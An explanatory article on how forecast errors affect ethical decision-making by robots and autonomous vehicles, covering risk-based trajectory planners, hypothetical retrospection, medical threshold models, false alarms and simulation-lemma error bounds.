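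The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It uses a trajectory above this limit only if no valid trajectory is within it, so the car stays behind a group of cyclists when overtaking them would be too dangerous. When choosing among valid trajectories within the limit, the planner considers comfort and travel time as well as risk. If there are none, it considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value for the limit because they think society should agree on one.

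A limit of this kind works only if the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Suppose the neural network predicts twice the true probability for every collision. The Bayes, equality and responsibility terms all double, so on their own they would still rank the trajectories in the same order. But risk counts twice as much relative to comfort and travel time, and some trajectories that would be acceptable at their true risk exceed the limit.

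### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Each planner drove 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight.

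Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The car's risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower under the ethical one. But these figures come from the planner's own risk model, so they mainly show that the planner minimises what it was designed to minimise.

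The simulated accidents are a better test, and they broadly confirmed the pattern, but the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They couldn't test the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

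Critics have mostly objected to the planner's principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report a published objection that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) relays a similar complaint that designers who combine ethical considerations in a planner's cost function don't make clear how they selected the principles or how the planner resolves conflicts between them.

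The formulas support the criticism that the principles conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives two road users a risk of 2% each, while another gives one of them 2% and the other 1%, with everything else the same. The second trajectory is better for one person and worse for nobody. With equal weights, the first scores 2 (an average of 2 plus a gap of 0) and the second scores 2.5 (an average of 1.5 plus a gap of 1). The planner prefers lower scores, so it chooses the first. Geisslinger's dissertation later took the weights from an experiment on people's preferences. That is a sensible method, but with two road users the problem remains whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk.

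### Better forecasts and more of them

A better path predictor ought to help a planner that depends so heavily on predicted paths. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) added an attention module to the neural network, which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of each road user's past movement. They ran the original planner and their version in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios.

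| | Original planner | Modified planner |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11%. Vulnerable road users are part of the "all other road users" group, so all of that group's improvement went to people in other vehicles. Wei and Wang had also added a term for total risk to the cost function, and they suspect that its weight caused the rise. Because they changed the predictor and the cost function together, their results can't show how much the better forecasts contributed.

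Tolksdorf and colleagues think the original planner lacks a forecast that accounts for what other people can see. It estimates risk only from what the car knows, although a driver with the car in her blind spot has much less idea of what it is about to do. They are right about this, but they also say, incorrectly, that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each side. Its harm formula includes the masses of both sides.

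Their own planner calculates risk twice, once from the car's point of view and once from every other road user's. It can minimise the car's risk alone, the others' alone, or the average of the two (collective risk). In 683 simulated scenarios, compared with minimising the car's risk alone, minimising collective risk lowered the calculated risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car merged into a narrow gap when the others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a wider gap further back when they couldn't.

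This planner needs a forecast of how predictable the car is to everyone around it. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that models for this are in their infancy, so they set the uncertainty by hand at one of three levels. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the reductions describe how much danger people would have reason to expect from their own point of view, not how many of them would get hurt. Near the hole, a robot planning this way would also have to estimate how much its swerve would surprise the woman.

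### Choosing what one could defend afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different way to handle uncertain outcomes, called hypothetical retrospection. Before choosing, the decision maker imagines looking back at the choice after each possible outcome. A good choice is one she could still defend whichever outcome occurred, given what she could have known at the time of choosing.

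*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains hypothetical retrospection with one of Hansson's examples. A person can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she has nothing, but she can defend her choice because she had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no such defence for giving up that chance. So she should toss the coin. She doesn't have to work out how many apples a holiday is worth, as she would to calculate expected utility.

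Kolker and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. An outcome of plan B is open to objection from an outcome of plan A if, by some moral theory, B's outcome is worse and plan A had been forecast to do better. Without the second condition, every piece of bad luck would count as a mistake. A plan's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in an outcome open to objection, summed over the theories. The algorithm selects the plan with the lowest total.

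Their test case is a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before an exam. The system's only information about the book comes from other students' borrowing records. The student has a 54% chance of passing with the recommendation and a 30% chance without it, and there is a 5% chance that the other students find out. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth -1, the system recommends the book. If discovery is worth -5, the expected values are 0.29 with the recommendation and 0.30 without it, so the system does not recommend the book. With the same values but a 4% chance of discovery, it would recommend the book.

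When values can't be measured on one scale, designers can sort them into classes, where anything in a higher class outweighs everything below it. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome in a higher class then takes priority however unlikely it is. If a holiday ranks in a higher class than an apple, an outcome model that gives an impossible holiday a one-in-a-billion chance would lead the planner to choose that chance over the apple.

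### The lost insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the library system's method from a single choice to sequences of choices. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads from one state to others with given probabilities. Its "multi-moral" version adds several moral theories, each with its own measure of what matters, and a ranking of the theories that allows ties.

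Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. A delivery will arrive in two hours. Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

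If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4, so a planner that maximises expected utility steals. A theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law favours waiting. If Hal's planner ranks one of these theories above the other, it chooses the action favoured by the higher-ranked theory.

If the two theories have equal rank, the planner compares the objections to each act. Under the utilitarian theory, waiting is open to objection in every outcome where Hal dies, which gives it a non-acceptability of 0.84. Under the ban on theft, stealing is open to objection in every outcome, because Hal always breaks the law, which gives it a non-acceptability of 1. The planner chooses to wait because waiting has the lower score. Equal rank therefore favors the ban, since an act that is certain to break a rule is open to objection in every outcome.

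Kolker and colleagues evaluated the algorithm on a longer version of the story. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and Hal dies with probability 0.6 in every ten-minute step without insulin. He has a 20% chance of arrest if he goes to Carla's house. Once he has taken her insulin, she dies with probability 0.1 in each step. They used separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's.

| Theories | Plan selected | Non-acceptability |
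|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla tied | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla ranked above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal ranked above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Hal and Carla tied, with a ban on theft | Steal | 0.237 |
| Same, but the ban allows theft with compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

(The published table lists the last run with Hal ranked above Carla, but its result fits a tie.)

In the first case, stealing helps Hal only slightly more than it harms Carla, though Kolker and colleagues say it matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. Stealing raises Hal's expected utility by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10. Since each death counts as −10, Hal's chance of survival rises by 12.8 percentage points, which is also the chance that he lives through two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). Carla's chance of survival falls by about 11 points.

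The non-acceptability scores do not show how close this is. Stealing scores 0.109, roughly the chance that Carla dies. Waiting would score almost 1 by the same rule, because Hal nearly always dies and stealing would give him better odds. The size of that improvement does not affect the score, so waiting would still score almost 1 if stealing improved his chances by only one in a thousand.

The ban on theft now adds only 0.128 to the score for stealing, because in 87.2% of futures Hal dies or gets arrested before he can take anything. In the two-hour version he always completed the theft, and the same ban was enough to make him wait. So the more likely he is to die on the way to Carla's house, the less the ban counts against setting out to rob her.

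The algorithm solved each of these cases in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the story has only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the algorithm had to examine at least 84% of them. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. A robot with half a second to decide whether to run into somebody couldn't use it in this form.

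### Which errors change the choice

Kolker and colleagues present hypothetical retrospection as an improvement on maximising expected utility, but the two methods always select the same plan if the only ethical theory applied is one that compares expected utilities. An objection to a plan requires an alternative with higher expected utility, so the plan with the highest expected utility faces none. Every other plan faces at least one, because it has an outcome that is worse than the best outcome of that plan. With a single theory of this kind, both methods therefore tolerate the same errors, namely any that don't change which plan has the highest expected utility.

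The methods can choose differently when a second theory is added. Suppose the woman near the hole has a 90% chance of falling. Standing still has an expected harm of 9 and bumping her has 4, so a robot that minimises expected harm bumps her. Now add an equally ranked ban on knocking into people. Standing still is objectionable under the harm theory with probability 0.9, while bumping her is objectionable under the ban with probability 1, so the robot stands still. It would do the same at any probability of a fall below 100%, which makes its choice almost immune to forecast error, but only because the forecast barely affects the choice.

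Absolute rules can also be very sensitive to tiny probabilities. In the 2025 version, a ban depends only on whether an action has any chance of breaking it. A path predictor based on normal distributions gives every movement near people some chance of a collision, however small. A ban on collisions would treat all those movements alike and rule out none of them. The 2023 version compares the probabilities of breaking the rule, so it would still prefer the safer movement.

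A missing outcome affects each method differently. Expected utility is off by the outcome's probability multiplied by its harm, which may be small if the outcome is rare. Geisslinger's maximin term can be off by the full harm because it doesn't weight harm by probability. In hypothetical retrospection, there can be no objection to an outcome that the model leaves out, so a plan can reach a non-acceptability of zero only because the model left out everything that could go wrong.

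## How accurate a forecast must be to leave the choice unchanged

An outcome model can be badly wrong without changing what the robot does. Suppose the woman near the hole has a 90% chance of falling if the robot stands still, but the model predicts 60%. The true expected harm of standing still is 9 and the forecast is 6. Both exceed the expected harm of 4 for bumping her, so the robot makes the right choice despite an error of 30 percentage points. If her true chance is 42% and the model predicts 38%, the error is only 4 points, but it lowers the forecast harm of standing still from 4.2 to 3.8. That is below the 4 for bumping her, so the robot lets her walk on when it should have intervened.

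How large a forecast's error can be without changing the choice depends on the decision margin, which is the difference in expected harm between the best action and the next best. The true margin is 5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so a designer cannot use any single accuracy figure to judge whether an outcome model is good enough.

In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) describe the same problem for a firm that wants to send a customer an offer only if it raises the customer's chance of buying by at least 1%. Overestimating the effect doesn't change the choice if the true effect is above 1%, and neither does underestimating it if the true effect is below 1%. A model with larger errors can therefore lead to better choices than one with smaller errors. For example, if the woman's true chance of falling is 45%,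 an estimate of 90% leads to the right choice and an estimate of 38% leads to the wrong one.

Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude that developers should, if possible, train a model to pick the right action rather than to estimate effects accurately. That makes sense for a firm that applies one cut-off to all its customers, but less so for a robot, because its cut-off changes with the depth of the hole and the frailty of the person, and a model trained for one cut-off may do badly at another. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) calls the question of when inaccurate estimates are good enough for decisions "large, important, and mostly understudied".

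### What a known error guarantees

If a designer knows how large the errors can get, a little algebra shows when the choice is safe. Suppose the forecast harm of every action is within *e* of its true expected harm. The robot selects action A, which has the lowest forecast, over some other action B. Let *F* be the forecast harm of an action and *T* its true expected harm. In the worst case, A is really *e* more harmful than its forecast and B is *e* less harmful, so

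*T*(B) − *T*(A) ≥ *F*(B) − *F*(A) − 2*e*

If the forecast margin, *F*(B) − *F*(A), is greater than 2*e*, the right-hand side is positive, so A is actually better than B. If the margin is smaller, A may be the wrong choice, but it can be worse than B by at most 2*e* because *F*(B) is at least as large as *F*(A).

Suppose *e* is 1. If the robot forecasts a harm of 7 for standing still and 4 for the bump, the margin of 3 exceeds 2*e*, so the bump is certainly the right choice. If it forecasts 4.5 and 4, the true values could be 3.5 and 5, and the bump would then do 1.5 more harm than standing still. A wrong choice can do at most 2*e* minus the forecast margin in extra harm. This limit is highest when the two forecasts are nearly equal, which is also when the robot is most likely to choose wrongly.

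*MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a machine-learning architecture, proves both results, but it states the first in terms of the true margin. If the true margin is greater than 2*e*, the robot will choose correctly. However, the robot has only its forecasts, which can make the margin look up to 2*e* smaller than it is, so the true margin must exceed 4*e* before the robot can always verify that its choice is safe.

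The bound *e* has to hold for every action in the situation the robot is in. An average error from testing doesn't establish this, as *MMLA* also points out. A model that is wrong by 0.1 in 99 situations and by 6 in the hundredth has an average error of only about 0.16. The bound is also harder to meet when there are more actions. If each forecast is within *e* 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 30 forecasts on the e-puck's grid are within *e* only about 74% of the time. The robot then selects the action with the lowest forecast, so it tends to choose actions whose harm the model has underestimated.

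These results cover one choice, but the consequence engine chooses again every half second, and the losses can add up. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a version for sequences of choices in which each step counts *γ* times as much as the step before, with *γ* between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot knows exactly what each step does, but its estimates of everything after that step can be wrong by up to *e*. If it always takes the step that looks best, it loses at most 2*γe* / (1 − *γ*) in total. With *γ* = 0.9, this is 18*e*.

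### Errors that do no damage

The factor of 2 in the bound allows for two errors in opposite directions. If only one action's forecast can be wrong, a margin of *e* is enough. Near the hole, the harm of the bump is fixed at 4, so only the forecast for standing still depends on the woman's chance of falling.

If every action's forecast is wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel when the robot compares actions with one another. Suppose a cyclist behind the woman adds an expected harm of 1 to her score whatever the robot does. A model that overlooks the cyclist gives 5 and 4 instead of the true values, 6 and 5, but the difference between the actions is still 1. The errors don't cancel when the robot checks each action against a fixed limit, such as the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner, because a shared error can put every trajectory on the wrong side of the limit.

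An error in a single forecast can also be harmless if it widens the margin. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) gives an example from health economics, where analysts judge a treatment by its extra cost per year of healthy life gained. Biased data made this cost look much higher than it was for one treatment. The treatment wasn't cost-effective even at its true cost, so the bias moved the estimate further from the cut-off and the conclusion was still correct. But the paper warns that the same kind of bias could change the decision in more complicated models, where one biased number affects many later calculations.

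### The threshold probability

Near the hole, the choice depends on *p*, the woman's chance of falling if the robot stands still. Counting only harm to her, and assuming that a bump always prevents the fall, standing still has an expected harm of 10*p* and bumping her has 4. Bumping is better when 10*p* > 4, so the threshold probability is 0.4. The robot can tolerate any error in *p* that leaves the forecast on the same side of 0.4 as the true value. (If the robot's own score of 4 for the collision counted equally, the threshold would be 0.8.)

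Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this calculation to medicine in 1975, for doctors who have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as

threshold = 1 / (1 + *B* / *H*)

where *B* is the net benefit of treating somebody who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating somebody who doesn't. A needless bump does a harm of 4, so *H* is 4. *B* is 6, because a rescue replaces a harm of 10 with a harm of 4. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + 6/4) = 0.4. It is easy to use 10 for *B* by mistake, which would lower the threshold to 0.29 and make the robot bump people whom it should leave alone.

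Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions behind the model in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. The patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment does the same harm whether or not the patient is ill. The hole scenario has matching assumptions, which would often be false for a real robot. A bump might fail to stop the woman, or even push her into the hole.

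Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the formula to treatments that work only some of the time and to patients who mind the side effects more than usual. Applied to the hole, their version is

threshold = (*v* × 4) / (*r* × 10)

where *r* is the share of falls that a bump prevents and *v* is how heavily the woman weighs the harm of a bump relative to the harm of a fall. If bumps prevent 80% of falls, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If they prevent 40% or fewer, bumping her is never worth it. If bumps always work but she minds them twice as much as the score suggests, the threshold is 0.8.

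A single threshold applies when the robot has to act at once. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), uses two thresholds for doctors who can order a test first. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and in between orders the test and acts on the result. Suppose the robot has time for one more look at the woman, which would correctly identify 90% of people who would fall and 90% of people who wouldn't. Taking the look and acting on it has an expected harm of 4.2*p* + 0.4. This is lower than the expected harm of standing still when *p* is above about 0.07, and lower than that of an immediate bump when *p* is below about 0.86. So when the robot has time to wait, a rough first forecast is enough over most of the range of *p*.

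The threshold also explains why model C did so badly in the earlier trial with a safety net. It ranked the two groups correctly and overestimated both risks by similar amounts, but only its error for the safer group (45% instead of 10%) crossed 0.4. That error accounts for all the extra harm compared with model B. *From explainability to clinical actionability* similarly warns that a medical AI model can rank patients well by risk but estimate those risks too inaccurately for a decision that depends on a threshold.

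### Rare dangers and false alarms

Most people who walk towards a hole see it and stop. Suppose that only 1% would fall, and that the robot has an alarm that goes off for 95% of the people who would fall and stays silent for 95% of those who wouldn't.

Out of 10,000 people, 100 would fall, and the alarm goes off for 95 of them. It also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 who wouldn't fall. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16%. This is far below the 40% threshold, so the robot should ignore the alarm.

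If the robot bumps everyone who sets off the alarm, and a bump always prevents a fall, the 590 bumps cause a harm of 2,360 and the 5 missed falls add 50, for a total of 2,410, or about 0.24 per person. If the robot never intervenes, 100 falls cause a harm of 1,000, or 0.10 per person. Although the alarm is 95% accurate, acting on it more than doubles the harm.

Better detection of falls would hardly help. Each real alarm gains 6 and each false one loses 4, so 95 real alarms can offset at most 142 false ones. The false-alarm rate therefore has to drop from 5% to about 1.4% before an alarm justifies intervening. Detecting all 100 falls instead of 95 would raise the permitted rate only to about 1.5%.

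The same alarm can be useful somewhere more dangerous. The table gives expected harm per person.

| People who would fall | Alarms that are real | Never intervene | Act on alarms | Bump everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 89% | 3.00 | 1.43 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 99.7% | 9.50 | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Acting on the alarm becomes worthwhile when about 3.4% of people would fall. In the last row, a person who doesn't set off the alarm still has a 50% chance of falling, so the robot does slightly better by bumping everyone.

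In medicine, *Decision curve analysis* describes a method for comparing a prediction model with the alternatives of treating everybody and treating nobody. The method, which dates from 2006, calculates a net benefit, and *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the formula:

net benefit = real alarms / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

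Here *n* is the number of people and *t* is the threshold probability. With the 1% rate and a threshold of 0.4, the net benefit is 0.0095 − 0.0495 × 2/3, or about −0.024. A negative value means the alarm does more harm than never intervening. Multiplying 0.024 by 6, the harm each rescue saves, gives 0.14, the difference between 0.10 and 0.24.

A laboratory trial can easily hide this problem, because if half the people in the trial would fall, 95% of alarms are real. In the first trials of Winfield's robot, the proxy always headed for the hole, so they could not show how often the robot would intervene needlessly.

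A robot that checks every half second also has many chances to be wrong. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of the people who weren't in danger would set off at least one alarm in ten seconds. The robot could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors in successive checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would be 0.25% and about 78% of double alarms would be real. But successive errors often have the same cause, such as the misaligned map in the e-puck experiments, in which case the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

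### How wrong the insulin forecast could be

When a planner has more than one uncertain number, the threshold for each depends on the others. A simple way to find a threshold is to vary one number until the preferred option changes, a form of sensitivity analysis. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, Pauker and Kassirer included such an analysis in their 1975 paper to judge how sound their conclusions were when the probabilities, costs and benefits were uncertain.

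The lost-insulin case has a wide margin by this test. Kolker and colleagues give Hal a 0.6 risk of dying in each of the two hours that he waits for his delivery. If the hourly risk is *q*, waiting has an expected harm of

10 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)

Stealing Carla's insulin has an expected harm of 5. Waiting has a lower expected harm if (1 − *q*)² is greater than 0.5, so the hourly risk *q* must be below about 0.29. A planner that minimises expected harm would therefore steal the insulin whether the hourly risk was 0.3 or 0.6.

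However, this tolerance assumes that every other number is right. In the original case, stealing leaves Carla with a 0.25 chance of dying. If the true figure is 0.5 and nothing else changes, stealing has an expected harm of 7.5 and the threshold for *q* rises to 0.5. If the delivery is also only one hour away, waiting has an expected harm of 6 at the stated risk, so the planner should wait. Errors in these two numbers can therefore make stealing the wrong choice even when the hourly risk is correct.

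The library system has almost no margin for error. With a value of −5 for discovery, recommending the book is better if the chance that other students find out is below 4.8%. The forecast is 5%, so an error of a fifth of a percentage point can change the recommendation. Kolker and colleagues also let users enter probabilities in words, using a scale that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent devised. On this scale "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 points. That range includes the 4.8% threshold, so the phrase is too imprecise to determine the recommendation.

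### Strict priorities

The 2*e* results assume a rule that adds up expected harm. They give much less protection against forecast errors when a rule ranks one party's harm strictly above another's.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine as a filter of this kind. The filter keeps the actions with the lowest score for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest score for the robot. The robot picks whichever remaining action takes it closest to its goal. Because the only scores are 0, 4 and 10, several actions often tie on the human score and pass to the next stage.

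If the scores are expected harms instead, exact ties almost never occur. Suppose going left gives the woman an expected harm of 0.02 and leaves the robot safe, while going right gives her 0.01 and drops the robot into the hole. The filter keeps only "right", so the robot destroys itself to lower her chance of falling from 0.2% to 0.1%. If a tiny error swapped her two scores, the robot would go left and survive.

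The 2*e* bound still protects the woman, since the filter minimises her forecast harm before anything else. Nothing limits the loss to whatever ranks lower, which can include a person. Kolker and colleagues note that if Hal's life ranks above Carla's, any chance of saving Hal is worth risking Carla. A one-in-a-million difference in Hal's forecast could then decide whether Carla loses her insulin.

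Near-ties are also normal for a robot among people. Most of the time, nobody is in danger and every action is equally safe for them, so the true margin between the actions is zero. A forecast error of any size can then determine which actions pass the filter.

The opposite mistake is to forecast that actions will have equally good outcomes when they won't. Dennis and colleagues tested their filter on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre and two simulated humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The simulation detected danger only once a human was next to the hole, so at the start it predicted that the humans would be equally safe whatever the robot did. The robot therefore drove to the far corner to get closer to its goal. From there, the hole was often between it and the second human, who fell in about 72% of the time. The first human never fell in.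 Dennis and colleagues attribute the high figure to the robot's move to the corner, though they say their grid was much cruder than the original experiment.

Hypothetical retrospection has a similar weakness. One plan is open to objection from another only if it had a greater probability of violating the moral theory in question, but any difference is enough. Suppose two routes through a crowd have a 50% and a 51% chance of brushing against somebody. Under a ban on contact, the first route has a non-acceptability of 0 and the second has 0.51. If the forecast swaps the two probabilities, an error of one percentage point in each, the scores swap too. Each score then changes by 0.51, which can easily outweigh another moral theory's contribution to the total.

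### Treating small differences as ties

One fix is a tolerance band, which treats two actions as equally safe if their forecast harms differ by less than some amount. Kolker and colleagues' planner already has a similar test, which counts two utilities as equal if they differ by less than a small constant. But the planner uses this test only to decide when its calculations have converged, not to compare plans.

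The width of the band should depend on the forecast error. Forecasts for two equally harmful actions can differ by up to 2*e*, so the band must be at least that wide to include every true tie. But when two forecasts differ by 2*e*, the actual harms can differ by 4*e*. If *e* is 0.5, the robot could treat a safe action and one with a 20% chance of a fall as equally safe. A band that wide protects the robot but puts the woman at serious risk, so a designer who wants a tolerance band still needs good forecasts.

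Bands can also make comparisons go round in a circle. Suppose the band is 1 and the robot has three actions.

| Action | Harm to the woman | Harm to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.8 | 5 |
| C | 1.6 | 0 |

A and B count as equally safe for her, so B wins because it is better for the robot. C beats B for the same reason. But C is 1.6 worse for her than A, which is outside the band, so A beats C and the robot has no best action.

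Measuring every action against the one that is safest for her solves this, but the robot's choice can then depend on an action it would not take. The robot keeps A and B, which are within 1 of the lowest score, and selects B. If A drops off the list, B becomes the safest action, C is now within 1 of the lowest score, and the robot selects C. This matters for a robot like the NAO, whose list of actions itself depended on a forecast.

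Even a sensible band can let harm build up over repeated choices. With a band of 0.1, each choice can add one percentage point to the woman's chance of falling. A robot that chooses every half second could add that much 20 times in ten seconds. A designer can prevent this by limiting the total added risk over a whole encounter.

Despite these problems, a band is better than strict priority. The point at which a small error changes the choice is no longer at zero, where an ordinary robot spends most of its time. But a designer could avoid the sharp threshold by counting harm to the woman as, say, 50 times as important as harm to the robot and adding the two. The 2*e* results would then apply to the weighted sum. The drawback is that a large enough harm to the robot would outweigh a slight harm to her. Dennis and colleagues seem willing to accept that, since they list as a limitation of their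 filter that a robot can't move "too close" to a human to save itself from destruction.

### Errors in the harm scores

Even with a perfect forecast of the woman's chance of falling, the robot can choose wrongly if the harm scores are wrong. The threshold of 0.4 is the bump's score of 4 divided by the fall's score of 10, and both scores are somebody's judgement. A bump might score 2 for a healthy adult, which would lower the threshold to 0.2, or 7 for a frail person who could break a hip, which would raise it to 0.7. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with uncertainty about the value of outcomes.

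The scores also shouldn't already include probability. Winfield's original scale gives 10 to both likely and certain falls, so multiplying that 10 by the person's chance of falling would count the probability twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues found the same double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent.

After decades of work, doctors still disagree about how probable an illness must be to justify treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they usually weigh harms by intuition, treating malaria even when it isn't very probable but wanting near certainty before they start chemotherapy. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the threshold model is not widely used because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones doctors act on. They also found that many guidelines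 for patients who have had a blood clot class a risk of recurrence above 30% over five years as high, but they could not tell how anyone had calculated that figure.

A designer can still check whether the disagreement matters in a particular case. If reasonable people would score the bump anywhere from 2 to 6, the threshold lies between 20% and 60%. They would all want the robot to intervene if the woman had a 90% chance of falling, but at 50% they would disagree even if the forecast were exactly right.

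## How forecast error grows with time

A robot calculates the woman's chance of falling from many small predictions. It predicts where she will be in half a second, predicts the next half second from there, and continues up to its horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts. Each step can add an error, so the next step may start from a situation that is slightly wrong.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on how wrong such a forecast can become. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on machines that learn by trial and error. The lemma is about the total reward a machine collects, but similar reasoning gives a simple limit on the error in a predicted probability of harm.

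We first need a measure of the error in one step. Suppose the model gives the woman a 70% chance of walking on during the next half second and a 30% chance of stopping, while the true chances are 69% and 31%. The model has misplaced 1% of the probability, a share called the total variation distance. Let *d* be the largest value of this distance in any situation that could arise while the robot carries out a given plan.

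Now imagine running the model and the real world side by side, many times, from the same starting point. Their probabilities for the first step overlap by at least 1 − *d*, so we can pair up the runs so that at least that share of the pairs do the same thing. These pairs are still in identical situations, so at least 1 − *d* of them match on the second step too. After *T* steps, at least (1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup> of the pairs have matched throughout, and in each of those the woman has fallen in both runs or in neither. Only the remaining pairs can make the predicted probability of a fall differ from the true one, so

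|predicted − true| ≤ 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup>

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain the same factor by tracking how much the two sets of probabilities still overlap. They point out that the usual proof of the original lemma counts a new error at every step, even for probability that is already misplaced. For the chance of a fall, adding up the errors would give a limit of *dT*. With *d* = 0.01 and 120 steps, that limit is 1.2, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

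The table shows the limit for steps of half a second.

| Error per step (*d*) | Within 1 s | Within 10 s | Within 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.998 |

In the middle row (*d* = 0.01), with a threshold probability of 0.4, a robot that forecasts a 70% chance that the woman will fall within 10 s is right to bump her, because the true chance is at least 52%. Over 60 s, the lemma alone can never determine the right choice, since the true chance could be as low as 30% with a forecast of 100% and as high as 70% with a forecast of 0%. Even a forecast of zero stops justifying inaction after about 25 s, and a forecast of certain harm stops justifying a bump after about 46 s.

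### Why this is a worst case

The error reaches the limit only if the model is wrong by *d* in the same direction at every step. Lobel and Parr construct a case like this to show that nobody can improve their bound without further assumptions. In a version for the hole, the woman stands behind a locked gate, where she can't fall, but the model gives her a 1% chance of falling in each half second. After 10 s the model predicts an 18% chance of a fall, while the true chance is still zero.

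Real errors usually do less damage. Some of the misplaced probability concerns things that don't matter, such as which foot she puts forward, and some errors cancel out. There may also be only one moment when a fall is possible. If she is certain to reach the edge after eight seconds, and the only doubt is whether she will then stop, an error of 0.01 in the probability that she stops changes her predicted chance of falling by 0.01.

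For some outcome models, the lemma gives no useful limit. Winfield's simulator, for example, predicts one exact position for each robot. If it predicts that the woman will be 1 cm from where she actually is, an engineer would call the prediction good, but the prediction and the truth don't overlap, so *d* is 1 and the limit is 1 after a single step.

A bound based on distance works better here. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives one that researchers have derived in various forms. Suppose a single prediction is off by at most *ε*, and one step of the real motion multiplies the distance between two nearby starting points by at most *L*. After *K* steps, the error is at most

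*ε* (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*<sup>*K*−1</sup>)

With an error of 1 cm in each half-second step, this gives very different results for values of *L* that look similar.

| *L* | Largest error after 10 s | Largest error after 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 20 cm | 1.2 m |
| 1.1 | 57 cm | More than 9 km |

(Nobody walks 9 km in a minute, so by then the last bound has stopped being informative.)

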